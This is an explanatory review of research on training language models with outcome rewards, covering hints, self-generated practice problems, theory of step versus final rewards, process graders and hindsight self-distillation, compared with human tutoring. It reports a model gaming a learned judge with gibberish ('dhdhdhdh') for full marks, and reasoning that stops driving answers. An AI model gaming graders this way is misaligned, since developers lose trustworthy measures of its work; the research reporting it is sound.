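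The reliance penalty changed the hints. For a geometry problem about a moving line segment, the hint-writer trained with the penalty wrote an 18-word hint suggesting that the model express the intersection using a parameter and then eliminate the parameter. The hint-writer trained without the penalty wrote a 108-word hint that defined the coordinates and specified which equations to write. The model succeeded 38% of the time with the longer hint and 13% with the shorter one, but the longer hint left it less to work out.

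In another, less reassuring example, the problem asks for the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid, which is 25, and the supposedly conceptual hint mentions a result "just above 25". The rule against revealing answers evidently failed here, and a model could learn to use such a number without learning any geometry.

### A model that writes its own stepping stones

All these hints depend on someone or something having solved the problem. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, tried to do without solutions, easier problems or a stronger model. Their method, SOAR, starts with two copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a teacher and a student. The teacher writes practice problems and earns a reward only if practising on them makes the student better at the hard problems.

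Sundaram and colleagues collected competition problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts, 719 from the MATH dataset and 1,428 from the HARP dataset. They trained on half of each set and tested on the other half.

The teacher's prompt lists broad topics such as algebra and geometry, and asks for an original problem with an answer. It includes none of the hard problems. In early experiments, the teacher often copied sample questions when the prompt included them. The program discards badly formatted output and groups the remaining questions into sets of 64.

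For each set, the program trains four separate copies of the student for ten steps, rewarding them for matching the teacher's answers. It then tests them on 64 of the hard training problems. The teacher's reward for the set is

accuracy after practice − accuracy before practice

averaged over the four copies. Every question in the set gets the same reward, and reinforcement learning makes the teacher more likely to write questions like those in the better sets. The student then returns to its earlier state, so that the next sets start from the same place.

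When the average reward over three rounds exceeds one percentage point, a student that practised on the best set becomes the new starting point. The teacher then has to find questions that help this improved student. On 64 problems, one percentage point is less than one extra problem solved, so the teacher starts from very small improvements. This happened at most four times in a run, and the sets used to train the new starting students contained between 128 and 256 questions in total.

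Sundaram and colleagues tested whether the questions themselves were useful by training new students on them together with the hard training problems. The table gives results on the hard test problems, in percent.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@32 | HARP, pass@1 | HARP, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 7.5 | 0.2 | 6.4 |
| Hard problems only | 0.5 | 9.6 | 0.4 | 8.2 |
| Hard problems only, four times as many rollouts per problem | 1.4 | 12.4 | not tested | not tested |
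| Hard problems and SOAR's questions | 1.7 | 18.9 | 0.7 | 12.3 |
| Hard problems and 128 ordinary MATH problems | 2.1 | 21.8 | 0.6 | 11.9 |
| Hard problems and all 6,750 MATH training problems | 2.7 | 22.0 | 1.7 | 16.2 |

Sundaram and colleagues describe the improvement in pass@1 on MATH as fourfold, although the rise from 0.5% to 1.7% is about 3.4-fold. With one attempt per problem, the student solved about six of the 360 test problems instead of about two, so it still failed on nearly every attempt. With 32 attempts per problem, it solved about 68 instead of 35.

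Some of the gain in pass@1 might have been possible without a teacher. Training on the hard problems alone with four times as many rollouts reached 1.4%, and results for both methods varied between runs with a standard deviation of about one point. The evidence for SOAR is stronger at 32 attempts, where it solved 18.9% of the problems, compared with 12.4% for training without a teacher, though the variation there was also large. The untrained model solved 7.5% of the test problems within 32 new attempts, even though it had failed each of them 128 times before.

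The questions also helped on OlympiadBench, a third collection of problems, which was not used to train the teacher. Pass@32 was 6.9% with direct training, 10.6% with the questions developed for MATH, and 12.0% with those developed for HARP.

The best order again depended on the problems. On MATH, students did better when they practised on easier questions before hard ones. On HARP and OlympiadBench, performance under the same order improved briefly and then fell sharply, while mixing easier and hard questions throughout was more stable.

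### Useful questions with wrong answers

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers used as a judge, rated the answers fully correct for only 32.8% of the questions that had led to promotions. It rated 63% of the questions mathematically well-posed. One good example asks for the area of a one-metre path around a garden of 15 by 8 metres, and gives the correct answer of 50. Another asks for the value of x in "f(x) = (x² + 1)/(x − 1)" and gives the answer 2, although x can't be determined from that formula alone.

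Sundaram and colleagues conclude that the structure and variety of the questions matter more than the correctness of the answers. They compared SOAR with a teacher rewarded for writing moderately difficult questions, whether or not these helped on the hard problems. This teacher's answers were correct more often than SOAR's (55%), but students who trained on its questions reached only 14.1% on MATH with 32 attempts, and one of the three teachers trained this way produced almost no progress. Its questions had become very repetitive, scoring 10.8 on a measure of how many distinct ideas a set contains, compared with 28.3 for SOAR's questions and 34.9 for the untrained model's.

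It isn't clear how a student learns from a wrong answer key. Part of the explanation may be that many wrong answers do little harm. If the student never produces the teacher's wrong answer, all its attempts get about the same low score, so the question has almost no effect on its training. Most of the learning would then come from the questions with correct answers. Practice in formatting answers can't explain the whole result, because questions from the untrained teacher went through the same format check and were less reliably useful.

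Some of the untrained teacher's questions helped, so the model could already write good practice problems. Training made it do so more consistently, which resembles selecting existing abilities. But the trained teacher was no better than the original model at solving the hard problems. A model can apparently write exercises that lead towards a solution it can't yet find.

SOAR needs only the answers to several hundred hard problems, but each run took 32 high-end processors 48 to 60 hours, while training one new student took eight processors about 12 hours. On the hard MATH problems, 128 ordinary problems from the MATH training set worked at least as well as SOAR's questions. The method is therefore most useful when nobody has suitable easier problems. Sundaram and colleagues have tested it only on mathematics, with one small model.

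## Would feedback on the steps help, and where could it come from?

Easier problems and hints can give a stuck model its first successes, but GRPO still applies each final score to every token in the rollout. An alternative is to score each step separately. In theory, a large collection of final scores often contains nearly as much information as step scores would, and in practice reliable step scores are hard to obtain.

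### What final scores reveal about the steps

Suppose each step of a task earns some points and the outcome is the total. One total doesn't show how many points each step earned, but many totals can, just as you could work out the price of each item from the totals of enough different shopping baskets. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that this works for a fixed set of recorded attempts. Their method uses half of the data to find the step values whose sums best fit the totals. It then fills in those values for the other half and trains on them as if they had been recorded.

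They show that the error in predicting how well a new policy would do is at most proportional to

√( H³ × C × log(R/δ) / n )

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of recorded attempts, R is the number of candidate reward rules, and δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. C, which measures coverage, is the largest ratio of how often the new policy takes an action in a given situation to how often that action and situation occur together in the data. By this formula, a task twice as long needs eight times as many attempts for the same accuracy, which is a steep increase but far slower than exponential growth.

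The result depends on C being measured over single steps rather than whole attempts. Suppose a task has twenty steps with two options each, and the data come from random choices. A policy that always chooses correctly makes each correct choice twice as often as it appears in the data, so C is 2, even though the full sequence of twenty correct choices appears in only about one recorded attempt in a million.

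Jia and colleagues also consider how to turn outcomes into step rewards when a developer can have a model continue an attempt from any point. They prove that the developer can safely reward the change in expected success from each step, the quantity VinePPO estimated on the star graphs. Rewarding the expected success itself after each step can instead lead to a worse policy. For example, a pointless step in a nearly finished solution would score highly just because success was already likely.

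### When final scores hide the steps

A model in training usually has to produce its own data, and its early estimates can stop it from collecting the data that would correct them. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. Option A yields a total reward of 0.40 and option B yields 0.39. If a learner wrongly estimates A at 0.38, it will always choose B and receive the 0.39 it predicted, so it never tries A and never corrects the estimate. The paper presents an algorithm that avoids this problem by favouring optimistic estimates that still fit the data. The number of attempts it needs grows only polynomially with the task's length, provided that one reasonably sized data set could cover everything the possible policies might do.

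Without that condition, the difference between learning from step scores and learning from final scores can be enormous, even with only two steps. In the paper's example, the learner picks one direction from a long list and tries to match a hidden one. The first step's reward rises as the chosen direction gets closer to the hidden one, and the second step's reward falls by the same amount. The two cancel in the total, so every wrong direction succeeds two-thirds of the time. The right direction earns a small bonus that raises its success rate to seven-ninths.

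With step rewards, the learner can tell whether it is getting closer, and the number of attempts it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of dimensions. If it sees only the total reward, it has to try the directions one by one, and the number of directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In a hundred dimensions, the construction allows about 640 million directions.

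The way steps combine into an outcome also matters. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) study learning from recorded data that has only final scores. If the goal is the sum of the step rewards, the number of attempts needed grows with H⁴, where H is the number of steps in each attempt, compared with H³ when every step is scored. They prove that no method can avoid this extra factor of H in the worst case, even when the learner knows exactly what each action leads to.

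If every step must succeed, however, the number of recorded attempts a learner needs can grow as 2ᴴ. For example, a lock might have twenty switches and open only when all of them are in the right position. Almost every random attempt fails, and a failure doesn't show whether one switch was wrong or all of them were. By Ren and Xie's bound, a learner may need more than 260,000 recorded attempts to get reasonably close to the best policy. With feedback on each switch, it could work out the whole combination from one attempt.

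The required number of attempts becomes polynomial again if a difference in one step's reward is usually detectable in the outcome, and if planning ahead preserves that difference. Whether it is detectable depends partly on which policy produced the data. Hard mathematics problems resemble the lock, since one wrong step can ruin the answer. But a model that is already reliable at each step often reaches the right answer, so a harmful change to any one step would noticeably lower its success rate. These proofs support the earlier evidence that outcome rewards work much better once a model succeeds fairly often.

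They also assume methods that search for the best explanation of all the data, which GRPO doesn't do. Jia and colleagues suggest that any practical advantage of step feedback probably comes from weaknesses in current algorithms rather than a lack of information in the outcomes. If so, step feedback could still save a lot of training, as it did on the easier star graphs.

### Training a model to grade steps

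Process reward models score the individual steps of a solution. Early papers on them include Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023). *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2023 work found step-level feedback better than final outcomes alone for verifying solutions. Step-level feedback can also catch a solution that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning.

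Step labels are hard to obtain. People can mark each step, but this takes a lot of skilled work. Developers can instead have a model finish the solution several times from each step and label the step by whether any attempt succeeds. For a ten-step solution, eight attempts from each step would add 80 attempts. These labels can also be wrong, because a model may recover from a bad step and still reach the right answer. Developers can also copy the judgments of a stronger model, if one is available.

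Even with good labels, a model can learn to exploit its grader. In his interview with Patel, Karpathy said many labs were trying to use language models to grade partial solutions. He thinks a model trained against such a grader will almost certainly find outputs that fool it, so training might work for ten or twenty steps but not for a hundred or a thousand.

Karpathy described a case in which the reward suddenly jumped until the model appeared to have solved every mathematics problem perfectly. Its solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", yet the judge gave them full marks. The judge's training data had contained no such text. Developers can add examples like this with a score of zero, but Karpathy expects the new judge to have other weaknesses, which may be harder to find.

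This judge graded complete solutions, so the case is a warning about learned graders in general. But a grader that scores each step gives the policy many more scores to exploit. DeepSeek had similar trouble with both kinds of grader.

### Rereading an attempt with hindsight

Karpathy also complained that no language model reviewed its own finished work to decide which parts had gone well, though he had begun to see papers that tried to change this. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) have the model reread each attempt after seeing feedback on it. For a failed program, the feedback might be an error message with the line number and the input that caused the failure.

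The model doesn't write a new answer. It goes through the old one, and the algorithm calculates how likely each token would have been if the model had known the feedback from the start. In slightly simplified form, each token then gets its own advantage:

advantage = log( probability with the feedback / probability without it )

In one of their examples, the task is to write a function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n. The model writes a range ending in "n + 1", which in Python includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Suppose the model gave the "+ 1" a probability of 0.8 before reading the feedback and 0.1 after. Its advantage is then log(0.1/0.8), or about −2.1. The function's name is about as likely as before, so its advantage is about zero, whereas GRPO would have given both the same advantage.

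The algorithm also compares the probabilities of tokens the model didn't write, so it can make the correct ending more likely even when every rollout in a group failed. Calculating these probabilities adds little computation to training because the model doesn't have to generate more text.

On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of competitive programming problems, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with this method and 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO. The new method matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many rollouts. However, it also used the error messages, while GRPO used only the scores.

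Hübotter and colleagues also compared self-distillation with GRPO when both had only the scores. When one rollout in a group succeeded, self-distillation had the model reread the failed ones with the successful one as feedback. They trained two models on four science subjects and a tool-use task. After five hours, self-distillation averaged about 70% and GRPO about 67%, and self-distillation was ahead in seven of the ten comparisons. But about 70% of the combined gain came from chemistry with an OLMo 3 model, where self-distillation reached 80.0% accuracy and GRPO 56.7%. The benefit is therefore less certain when the environment returns no messages.

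Hübotter and colleagues also trained the model on single programming problems that it had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts. Self-distillation needed a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to have the same chance of finding a solution. Learning from failed attempts is an important advantage over ordinary outcome training, but the model has to understand the feedback well enough to use it. The gains were larger for larger models, and they warn that the method can do worse than GRPO on weaker ones.

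### Too much hindsight can make an agent worse

An agent that takes many actions needs feedback on each one, and the environment's replies often don't reveal which earlier decision was wrong. In Liu, Zhang and colleagues' *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026), a customer-service agent invents a customer's name to look up an account, and the environment replies that it can't find the user. Given only that reply, the model that rereads the attempt mostly flags the invented name, but the real mistake was using the search tool instead of asking the customer.

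In HINT, the model reads the whole finished attempt and its result, then writes a short comment on each action, sometimes with a suggested correction. It then rereads each action with the comment for that action, but without seeing any later actions. Training moves the policy towards the probabilities from this second reading. The comments resemble the hints that other methods give before an attempt, but here the model writes them afterwards and never sees them while acting.

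The table shows the success rates of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on retail customer-service tasks and on a simulated shopping website.

| Training | Information beyond the score | Customer service | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 27.2% | 21.8% |
| GRPO, eight rollouts per task | none | 33.2% | 65.0% |
| Rereading | the environment's reply to each action | 30.4% | 37.5% |
| Rereading | a complete successful attempt by another model | 22.5% | 17.4% |
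| Imitating the suggested corrections | the model's own comments | 29.1% | 46.7% |
| HINT, one rollout per task | the model's own comments and the environment's replies | 34.9% | 68.8% |

Showing the rereading model a complete successful attempt made the agent worse than it was before training. Liu and colleagues explain that the rereading model then favours actions that match the demonstration, even when they make no sense at that point in the agent's own attempt. Hints that reveal too much of a solution cause a similar problem. A brief explanation of what went wrong can be more useful than more detailed information about success.

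HINT slightly outperformed GRPO on the customer-service tasks with an eighth as many rollouts and about half the computing time. GRPO would have learned nothing from one rollout per task. One of the researchers checked 75 of the model's comments and judged 17.3% wrong and 14.7% empty or useless. Training still worked, probably because a bad comment only shifts some probabilities for one action. When the model had to imitate the suggested corrections, it could learn the mistakes directly, and it did much worse.

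Liu and colleagues ran GRPO and HINT three times each but most of the other methods only once. They acknowledge that HINT's lead over GRPO on customer service is small for this model. They don't expect HINT to help with mistakes that the model can't recognise afterwards. It suits errors such as invented details and repeated tool calls, which are fairly obvious once the attempt is over.

### Correct answers without useful reasoning

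Even if outcome rewards are enough to improve accuracy, they may not improve the reasoning that comes before the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested two properties of that reasoning, one of which was whether it affects the answer. They cut the reasoning off at each point and compared the probability of the model's eventual answer there with its probability after the full reasoning. If the probability is already the same at the start, the reasoning has little effect.

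To test whether someone else could follow the reasoning, they removed the final answer from it and gave the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, which answered once with the original question and once without it. If the two answers agree, the reasoning is clear enough to lead to an answer without the question. This test is lenient, since reasoning can pass with some steps missing.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-3B was trained on 40 kinds of puzzle and calculation, with rewards for correct answers. Accuracy generally improved, but the model's reasoning came to matter less to its answers on 19 tasks and became harder to follow on 17. The reasoning reliably improved in both respects only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. In geometry, for example, the model learned to write out slopes and equations that led to its answer. On a task that involved rearranging a grid of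 numbers, it became more accurate, but its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

Many of these tasks may not have needed written reasoning. On the tasks where the reasoning scored poorly on both measures, a model trained to answer immediately did about as well or better. The experiment shows that a correct answer is poor evidence that the reasoning produced it, at least for small models on tasks like these. It doesn't show that reasoning contributes nothing to the answer on hard mathematics problems.

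Yu and colleagues found that they could fix this either by fine-tuning the model on a small set of good worked examples before reinforcement learning, or by rewarding the two properties directly alongside correct answers. The added rewards improved the reasoning without lowering accuracy or requiring expert solutions. Step-level information may therefore be worth having even when it doesn't raise the score, because people need to be able to check how the model got its answer.

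### Learning to check steps from final verdicts

Outcome rewards can teach a model to examine steps if its task is to judge solutions rather than write them. Fan and colleagues give a model a problem and a proposed solution. The model thinks in writing, marks each step right or wrong, and then decides whether the whole solution is correct. It gets a reward of 1 if the final verdict is right and 0 otherwise, with no reward for its marks on the steps.

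In one of their examples, the problem is to compute 0 raised to a very large positive power. The proposed solution uses the rule that any positive number raised to the power 0 is 1, and gives the answer 1. A judge that detects that the solution swaps the base and the exponent will correctly reject it. Training reinforces this kind of checking if it leads to correct verdicts more often than guessing does.

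They prove a lower limit on how much the judge's written thoughts reveal about which steps are correct:

information about the steps ≥ uncertainty before thinking − uncertainty from wrong verdicts − uncertainty left once every step is known

The limit is high when the judge can't tell at a glance whether a solution is right but usually reaches the correct verdict after thinking, and when the steps largely determine the outcome. Mathematics often meets these conditions. The guarantee weakens if the judge can use a shortcut, if training doesn't make its verdicts accurate, or if an attempt can succeed despite bad steps. A weak model may also fail to express what it has detected in clear reasoning.

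Fan and colleagues tested their judges on ProcessBench, where a judge must find the first mistake in a mathematical solution or recognise that there is none. The score combines performance on flawed and correct solutions.

| Judge | Source of its training labels | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | people marking steps | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | repeated continuations from each step | 61.7 |
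| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | final outcomes only | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, before this training | none | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | final outcomes only | 85.2 |
| OpenAI's o1-mini | no special training as a judge | 87.9 |

Outcome labels clearly worked better than labels from repeated continuations in the fairest comparison, which is between the two versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The judge trained on human labels started from a different model, so its low score doesn't show that human labels are worse. The outcome-trained judges needed only about 3,200 solutions marked right or wrong.

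The gains were smaller for judging agents, as the theory predicts for tasks where success depends less closely on the steps. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's accuracy at finding an agent's first mistake rose from 43.7% to 49.1%, averaged over four benchmarks.

These results are compatible with Yu and colleagues' findings. In many of their puzzles, as in the shortcut case, the model could learn to answer without reasoning, so the outcome reward did not encourage it to write useful steps. A judge of long mathematical solutions, by contrast, usually has to look at the steps to reach the right verdict.

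Such a judge could provide inexpensive step feedback for training another model. But finding mistakes in existing solutions is easier than grading a model that is being trained to earn high marks. Fan and colleagues mainly tested the judge on finding mistakes and on choosing the best of eight finished answers. Neither test involved training a model to raise the judge's scores, which is the kind of training that produced "dhdhdhdh".

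## How does this compare with the way people are taught?

In *The Five Stages of Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026), Alex Strick van Linschoten drew a comparison with a school that sets the year's goals and then only urges its pupils to try harder. He thought this might fail with a two-year-old but work for a sixteen-year-old, whose brain is much more developed. If he is right, beginners need more than a goal and encouragement until they mature. Research on teaching supports the claim about beginners fairly well, but for older learners, knowledge of the subject seems to matter more than age. An experiment on two language models is consistent with this.

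### What a tutor does besides encourage

Wood (2021), in *Development of Helping and Tutoring Skills in Children*, describes toddlers trying to get a cookie out of a transparent tube. The goal is clear and toddlers pursue it without urging, but those who don't know the trick fail and usually get more and more frustrated. With training, children between eighteen months and two years learn it quite easily. This is an anecdote, not a test of teaching methods, but it fits the claim about two-year-olds.

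For *The Role of Tutoring in Problem Solving* (1976), David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross observed one tutor helping thirty children aged three to five to build a pyramid from blocks that fitted together with pegs. According to *Permanent Scaffolding of Social Expertise*, the tutor had instructions to let each child set the pace as far as possible and to help only at particular stages.

Older children needed less help with a construction task and made better use of it, according to revision notes on Coggle, a website for making study diagrams. The notes are a weak source, but the pattern is plausible. Three-year-olds completed 10% of the construction steps without help, four-year-olds 50% and five-year-olds more than 75%. Showing children what to do succeeded 40% of the time with three-year-olds and 80% with five-year-olds. The success rate of telling them what to do roughly tripled,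 from 18% to 57%.

Wood, Bruner and Ross called this kind of support "scaffolding". The left column of the table paraphrases their list of what a tutor does, as it appears in the University of Delaware's *Scaffolding Principles (by Bruner and his colleagues)*. The right column gives the closest counterpart in training a model.

| What the tutor does | Closest training method |
|---|---|
| Gets the child interested in the task | None: the training program makes the model attempt every task |
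| Simplifies the task so that the child can manage parts of it | Easier problems, including those written by SOAR, and partial solutions that fade out |
| Keeps the child working towards the goal | The outcome reward, but only after the attempt is over |
| Points out how the child's work differs from a good solution | Process rewards and hindsight feedback |
| Limits frustration | None: skipping problems the model always fails saves computation, not morale |
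| Demonstrates a good solution | Supervised fine-tuning on worked examples |

Hendrick notes in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding* that three of these functions are motivational and three are cognitive. A teacher who only says "try harder" addresses the student's interest, persistence and frustration, but doesn't simplify the task, correct mistakes or demonstrate anything. Developers mostly provide the cognitive functions. The training program runs the next attempt whether or not anyone encourages the model, and the methods that helped stuck models mostly simplified the task, corrected mistakes or gave a demonstration.

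*The SocialAI school*, a paper that applies Bruner's ideas to artificial agents, explains that in scaffolding, the adult controls the parts of a task that are still too hard for the child. The tutor in the 1976 study wasn't setting a series of problems from easy to hard. Mordig and colleagues, however, conclude from experiments on the order of problems that language models don't seem to benefit from the same form of scaffolding as people. Giving a model half of a solution is closer to scaffolding, and Fu found that this helped when the model would otherwise almost never succeed.

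Teachers often connect scaffolding with psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", the difference between what a child can solve alone and what the child can solve with help from an adult or more capable peers (quoted in OER Africa, 2024). Developers can measure something similar by comparing a model's success with and without a hint, as Fu did before training.

### A tutoring rule that failed to replicate

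In 1978, Wood, Heather Wood and David Middleton tested a simple rule that tutors should give more help after a failure and less after a success. They compared it with demonstrating the task, explaining it in words, and alternating between very little help and a great deal. They tested each method on only eight children. The rule appeared to work very well, with effects of 3.25 to 5.69 standard deviations, and it influenced teacher training for decades.

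*What it takes to tutor* (Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 285 children. Those whose tutors followed the rule did no better than the others. Hendrick reports that the other three groups performed much like their 1978 counterparts. Only the original eight children taught by the rule stood out, because they had made far more attempts at the task than children taught the same way in the new study. They may have been unusually keen.

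Liao and colleagues' self-hinting follows almost the same rule, giving the model a more detailed hint each time a whole group of attempts fails, and it brought modest gains in mathematics. One reason for the difference may be that a model that has given eight wrong answers has clearly failed, while it is hard to say whether a shy child who hasn't started yet has. Smit also suspects that many three-year-olds couldn't keep their attention on the task. Wood himself later said he couldn't tell in advance how long to let a particular learner struggle before helping.

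The failed replication casts doubt on one rule for adjusting how much a tutor helps. Every child in the experiment had a tutor, so the result doesn't show how the children would have done without help, and it doesn't support the school that only urges its pupils.

### Whether older pupils can discover things for themselves

In their well-known paper *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (2006), Kirschner, Sweller and Clark argue against leaving pupils to discover things for themselves. Working memory can hold only a few new items at a time, and they say a beginner who searches for a solution uses most of that capacity on the search. The beginner may then reach the answer without learning a method that works on the next problem. Studying a worked example leaves more capacity for learning the method.

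Hmelo-Silver, Duncan and Chinn replied in *Scaffolding and Achievement in Problem-Based and Inquiry Learning* (2007) that the attack had grouped very different kinds of teaching together. In problem-based and inquiry learning, they argued, pupils investigate a question with extensive help, including structured tasks, prompts and short explanations when they need them. The two sides disagreed about how much guidance these methods provide and how well they work, but neither defended giving pupils only goals.

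Alfieri, Brooks and colleagues' *Does Discovery-Based Instruction Enhance Learning?* (2011) separated assisted from unassisted discovery in two meta-analyses covering 164 studies. Across 580 comparisons, pupils who had to discover things unassisted scored 0.38 standard deviations lower than pupils who received explicit teaching. If scores follow a bell curve, the average unassisted pupil would rank at about the 35th percentile of the taught group. Across 360 other comparisons, pupils who had help with discovery, such as feedback, worked examples or requests to explain their reasoning, scored 0.30 standard deviations higher than pupils taught in other ways. These results suggest that pupils learning by discovery would learn less without such help, though the averages combine many subjects and ages and don't show that unassisted pupils learned nothing.

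The best support for Strick van Linschoten's point about older pupils is the expertise reversal effect, which Kalyuga, Ayres and colleagues described in 2003. Detailed guidance helps beginners, but it can slow down people who already know the subject, because they have to process explanations they don't need. In one of the underlying experiments, trade apprentices learning to program relay circuits did better with worked examples at first, but better by solving problems once they had more experience.

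By this account, the best way for the sixteen-year-old to learn a subject depends on how much they already know about it. After ten years of mathematics, the pupil may learn more from a hard problem than from another worked example. In the first week of Arabic, the same pupil is a beginner and needs to be taught.

Some evidence favours letting pupils struggle with a problem before they are taught how to solve it. In what Manu Kapur calls "productive failure", pupils attempt a problem they don't yet know how to solve, usually fail, and then have a lesson on it. In two randomized experiments he published in 2014, pupils who tried first understood the concept better and applied it better to new problems than pupils who had the lesson first. Sinha and Kapur's *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (2021) combined 53 studies and found an average advantage of 0.36 standard deviations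 for trying first. For pupils in the second to fifth grades, however, the results favoured having the lesson first, which fits the idea that older pupils can get more out of a struggle.

All these pupils were also taught the lesson, and failing prepared them to understand it. GRPO provides no explanation after eight failed attempts, so the model learns nothing from them. The training method closest to this kind of teaching is hindsight feedback, in which a model rereads its failed attempt after seeing what went wrong.

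### How hard practice should be

A pass/fail reward varies most when the model succeeds half the time. *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning* (Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues, 2019) derives a higher optimal success rate, about 85%, for tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right.

In their model, the task has a signal of strength Δ, for example the share of dots that move together. The learner perceives this signal with some random noise, and a more skilled learner has less noise. If β stands for skill and the noise follows a bell curve, then

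accuracy = Φ(β × Δ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A teacher can't change β directly but can choose Δ. The best choice is the one at which a small increase in skill raises accuracy the most. That increase is proportional to

Δ × φ(β × Δ)

where φ is the height of the bell curve. With no signal at all, Δ is zero and even a very skilled learner can only guess, so improving brings nothing. With a very strong signal, the learner is nearly always right already. The expression is largest when β × Δ = 1, which gives an accuracy of 84.1%, or roughly 85%. As the learner improves, the teacher has to weaken the signal to keep accuracy at that level.

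The table compares this gain with the variance of a pass/fail reward, each as a share of its maximum.

| Accuracy | Gain in accuracy from a little more skill | Variance of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 69% | 73% | 85% |
| 84% | 100% | 53% |
| 98% | 45% | 9% |

The two rules disagree most at 50% because a 50% success rate means different things in the two settings. In a task with two options, a coin toss is right half the time, so the successes may reflect no skill. Ran-Milo and colleagues' task with two possible endings had the same problem. In a mathematics problem with an open-ended answer, a guess is nearly always wrong, so a model that succeeds half the time has a real but unreliable ability. The two calculations also measure different things. Wilson and colleagues assume a learner that can follow the exact slope of its error rate, and calculate where that slope is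 steepest, whereas GRPO has to estimate the slope from a few samples, so it needs groups that contain both successes and failures.

The 85% figure also depends on the noise. With two other noise distributions, Wilson and colleagues get 82% and 75%. They tested the rule on two small neural networks and a computer model of how monkeys learn the dot task, but not on people. Wilson told Inverse that extra concentration helps most at 85% accuracy and doesn't help at all at 50% or 100%. If that holds for people, urging a pupil to try harder would work best when the pupil already gets most answers right. But the rule covers only simple tasks with a clear right answer, and Medical Xpress (2019) reports that Wilson wouldn't say that students should aim for a B average.

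Training animals is a closer parallel to outcome-based training than teaching people is, because animal trainers have to manage difficulty without explaining anything. To teach a dog to roll, fetch and sit, a trainer first rewards rolling, then only rolling followed by fetching, and finally only the full sequence. Tong, Iyer and colleagues simulated this in *Adaptive algorithms for shaping behavior*, using an artificial learner and a teacher whose only information was which past attempts had succeeded.

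In the simulation, adding one action each time the learner mastered the current sequence stopped working if the untrained learner had less than about a 15% chance of taking the right action at each step. After each addition, the learner failed several times in a row, which weakened the actions it had already learned. The best teachers went back to shorter sequences when this happened, then tried again. GRPO would not cause this unlearning when a whole group fails, because every advantage would be zero. The result is still a reason not to increase difficulty steadily for a weak learner.

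### Two models of the same size

To test the age comparison on models, we need two learners with the same goal and the same practice. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which have about three billion weights each, on Countdown. In this puzzle, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can combine 25, 30, 3 and 4 to reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, with a bonus of 0.1 for the right format.

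Both models began with similarly low scores. After 250 training steps, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Qwen's improvement began around step 30, when its responses became much longer.

Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the models' written reasoning: checking results, abandoning an approach that isn't working, setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the target. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama. A reward can strengthen a habit only if the habit already appears in some successful attempts, so Llama gave the training far fewer instances to reinforce.

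They then fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 Countdown attempts in which a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, demonstrated these habits. When they repeated the reinforcement learning, Llama did as well as Qwen or better. The demonstrations worked just as well when all their answers were wrong. Examples with no reasoning, or with meaningless filler of the same length, left Llama at 30% to 35%, so merely writing more didn't help. During training, Llama checked its work and abandoned failing approaches more often, but used the other two habits less.

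Llama resembles a pupil who gets little from being told to try harder until someone shows them how to check their work. Llama can't have benefited from copying solutions when the answers it was shown were wrong. It learned a way of working, and the outcome reward then taught it to apply that method to get right answers.

Size, perhaps the closest thing a model has to a more developed brain, helped only partly. Llama-3.1-70B, which has more than twenty times as many weights as the small Llama, showed more of these habits but still rarely abandoned a failing approach. The training text made a larger difference. Gandhi and colleagues further pretrained the small Llama on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web pages, selected and rewritten to include the habits. After reinforcement learning, it performed about as well as Qwen. The same amount of mathematical text without the habits led to only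 limited improvement.

This is good evidence that a brief demonstration can turn a model that barely responds to outcome rewards into one that responds well. It is weaker evidence for the researchers' claim that these habits are necessary, since Llama made some progress without them and might have developed them with longer training. Gandhi and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on only two small models and one kind of puzzle, and they expect other habits to matter in programming or creative writing.

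### Explanations, questions and thousands of attempts

A teacher can explain a mistake, while an outcome reward only marks the answer as wrong. In the earlier counting problem, a pupil who hears that the multiples of 15 are multiples of both 3 and 5 may see at once why 467 is too low, and avoid the same error in the next problem. A model can also use an explanation if someone puts it in the prompt, but the benefit lasts only if training changes the weights, and success with a hint doesn't always carry over to problems without one.

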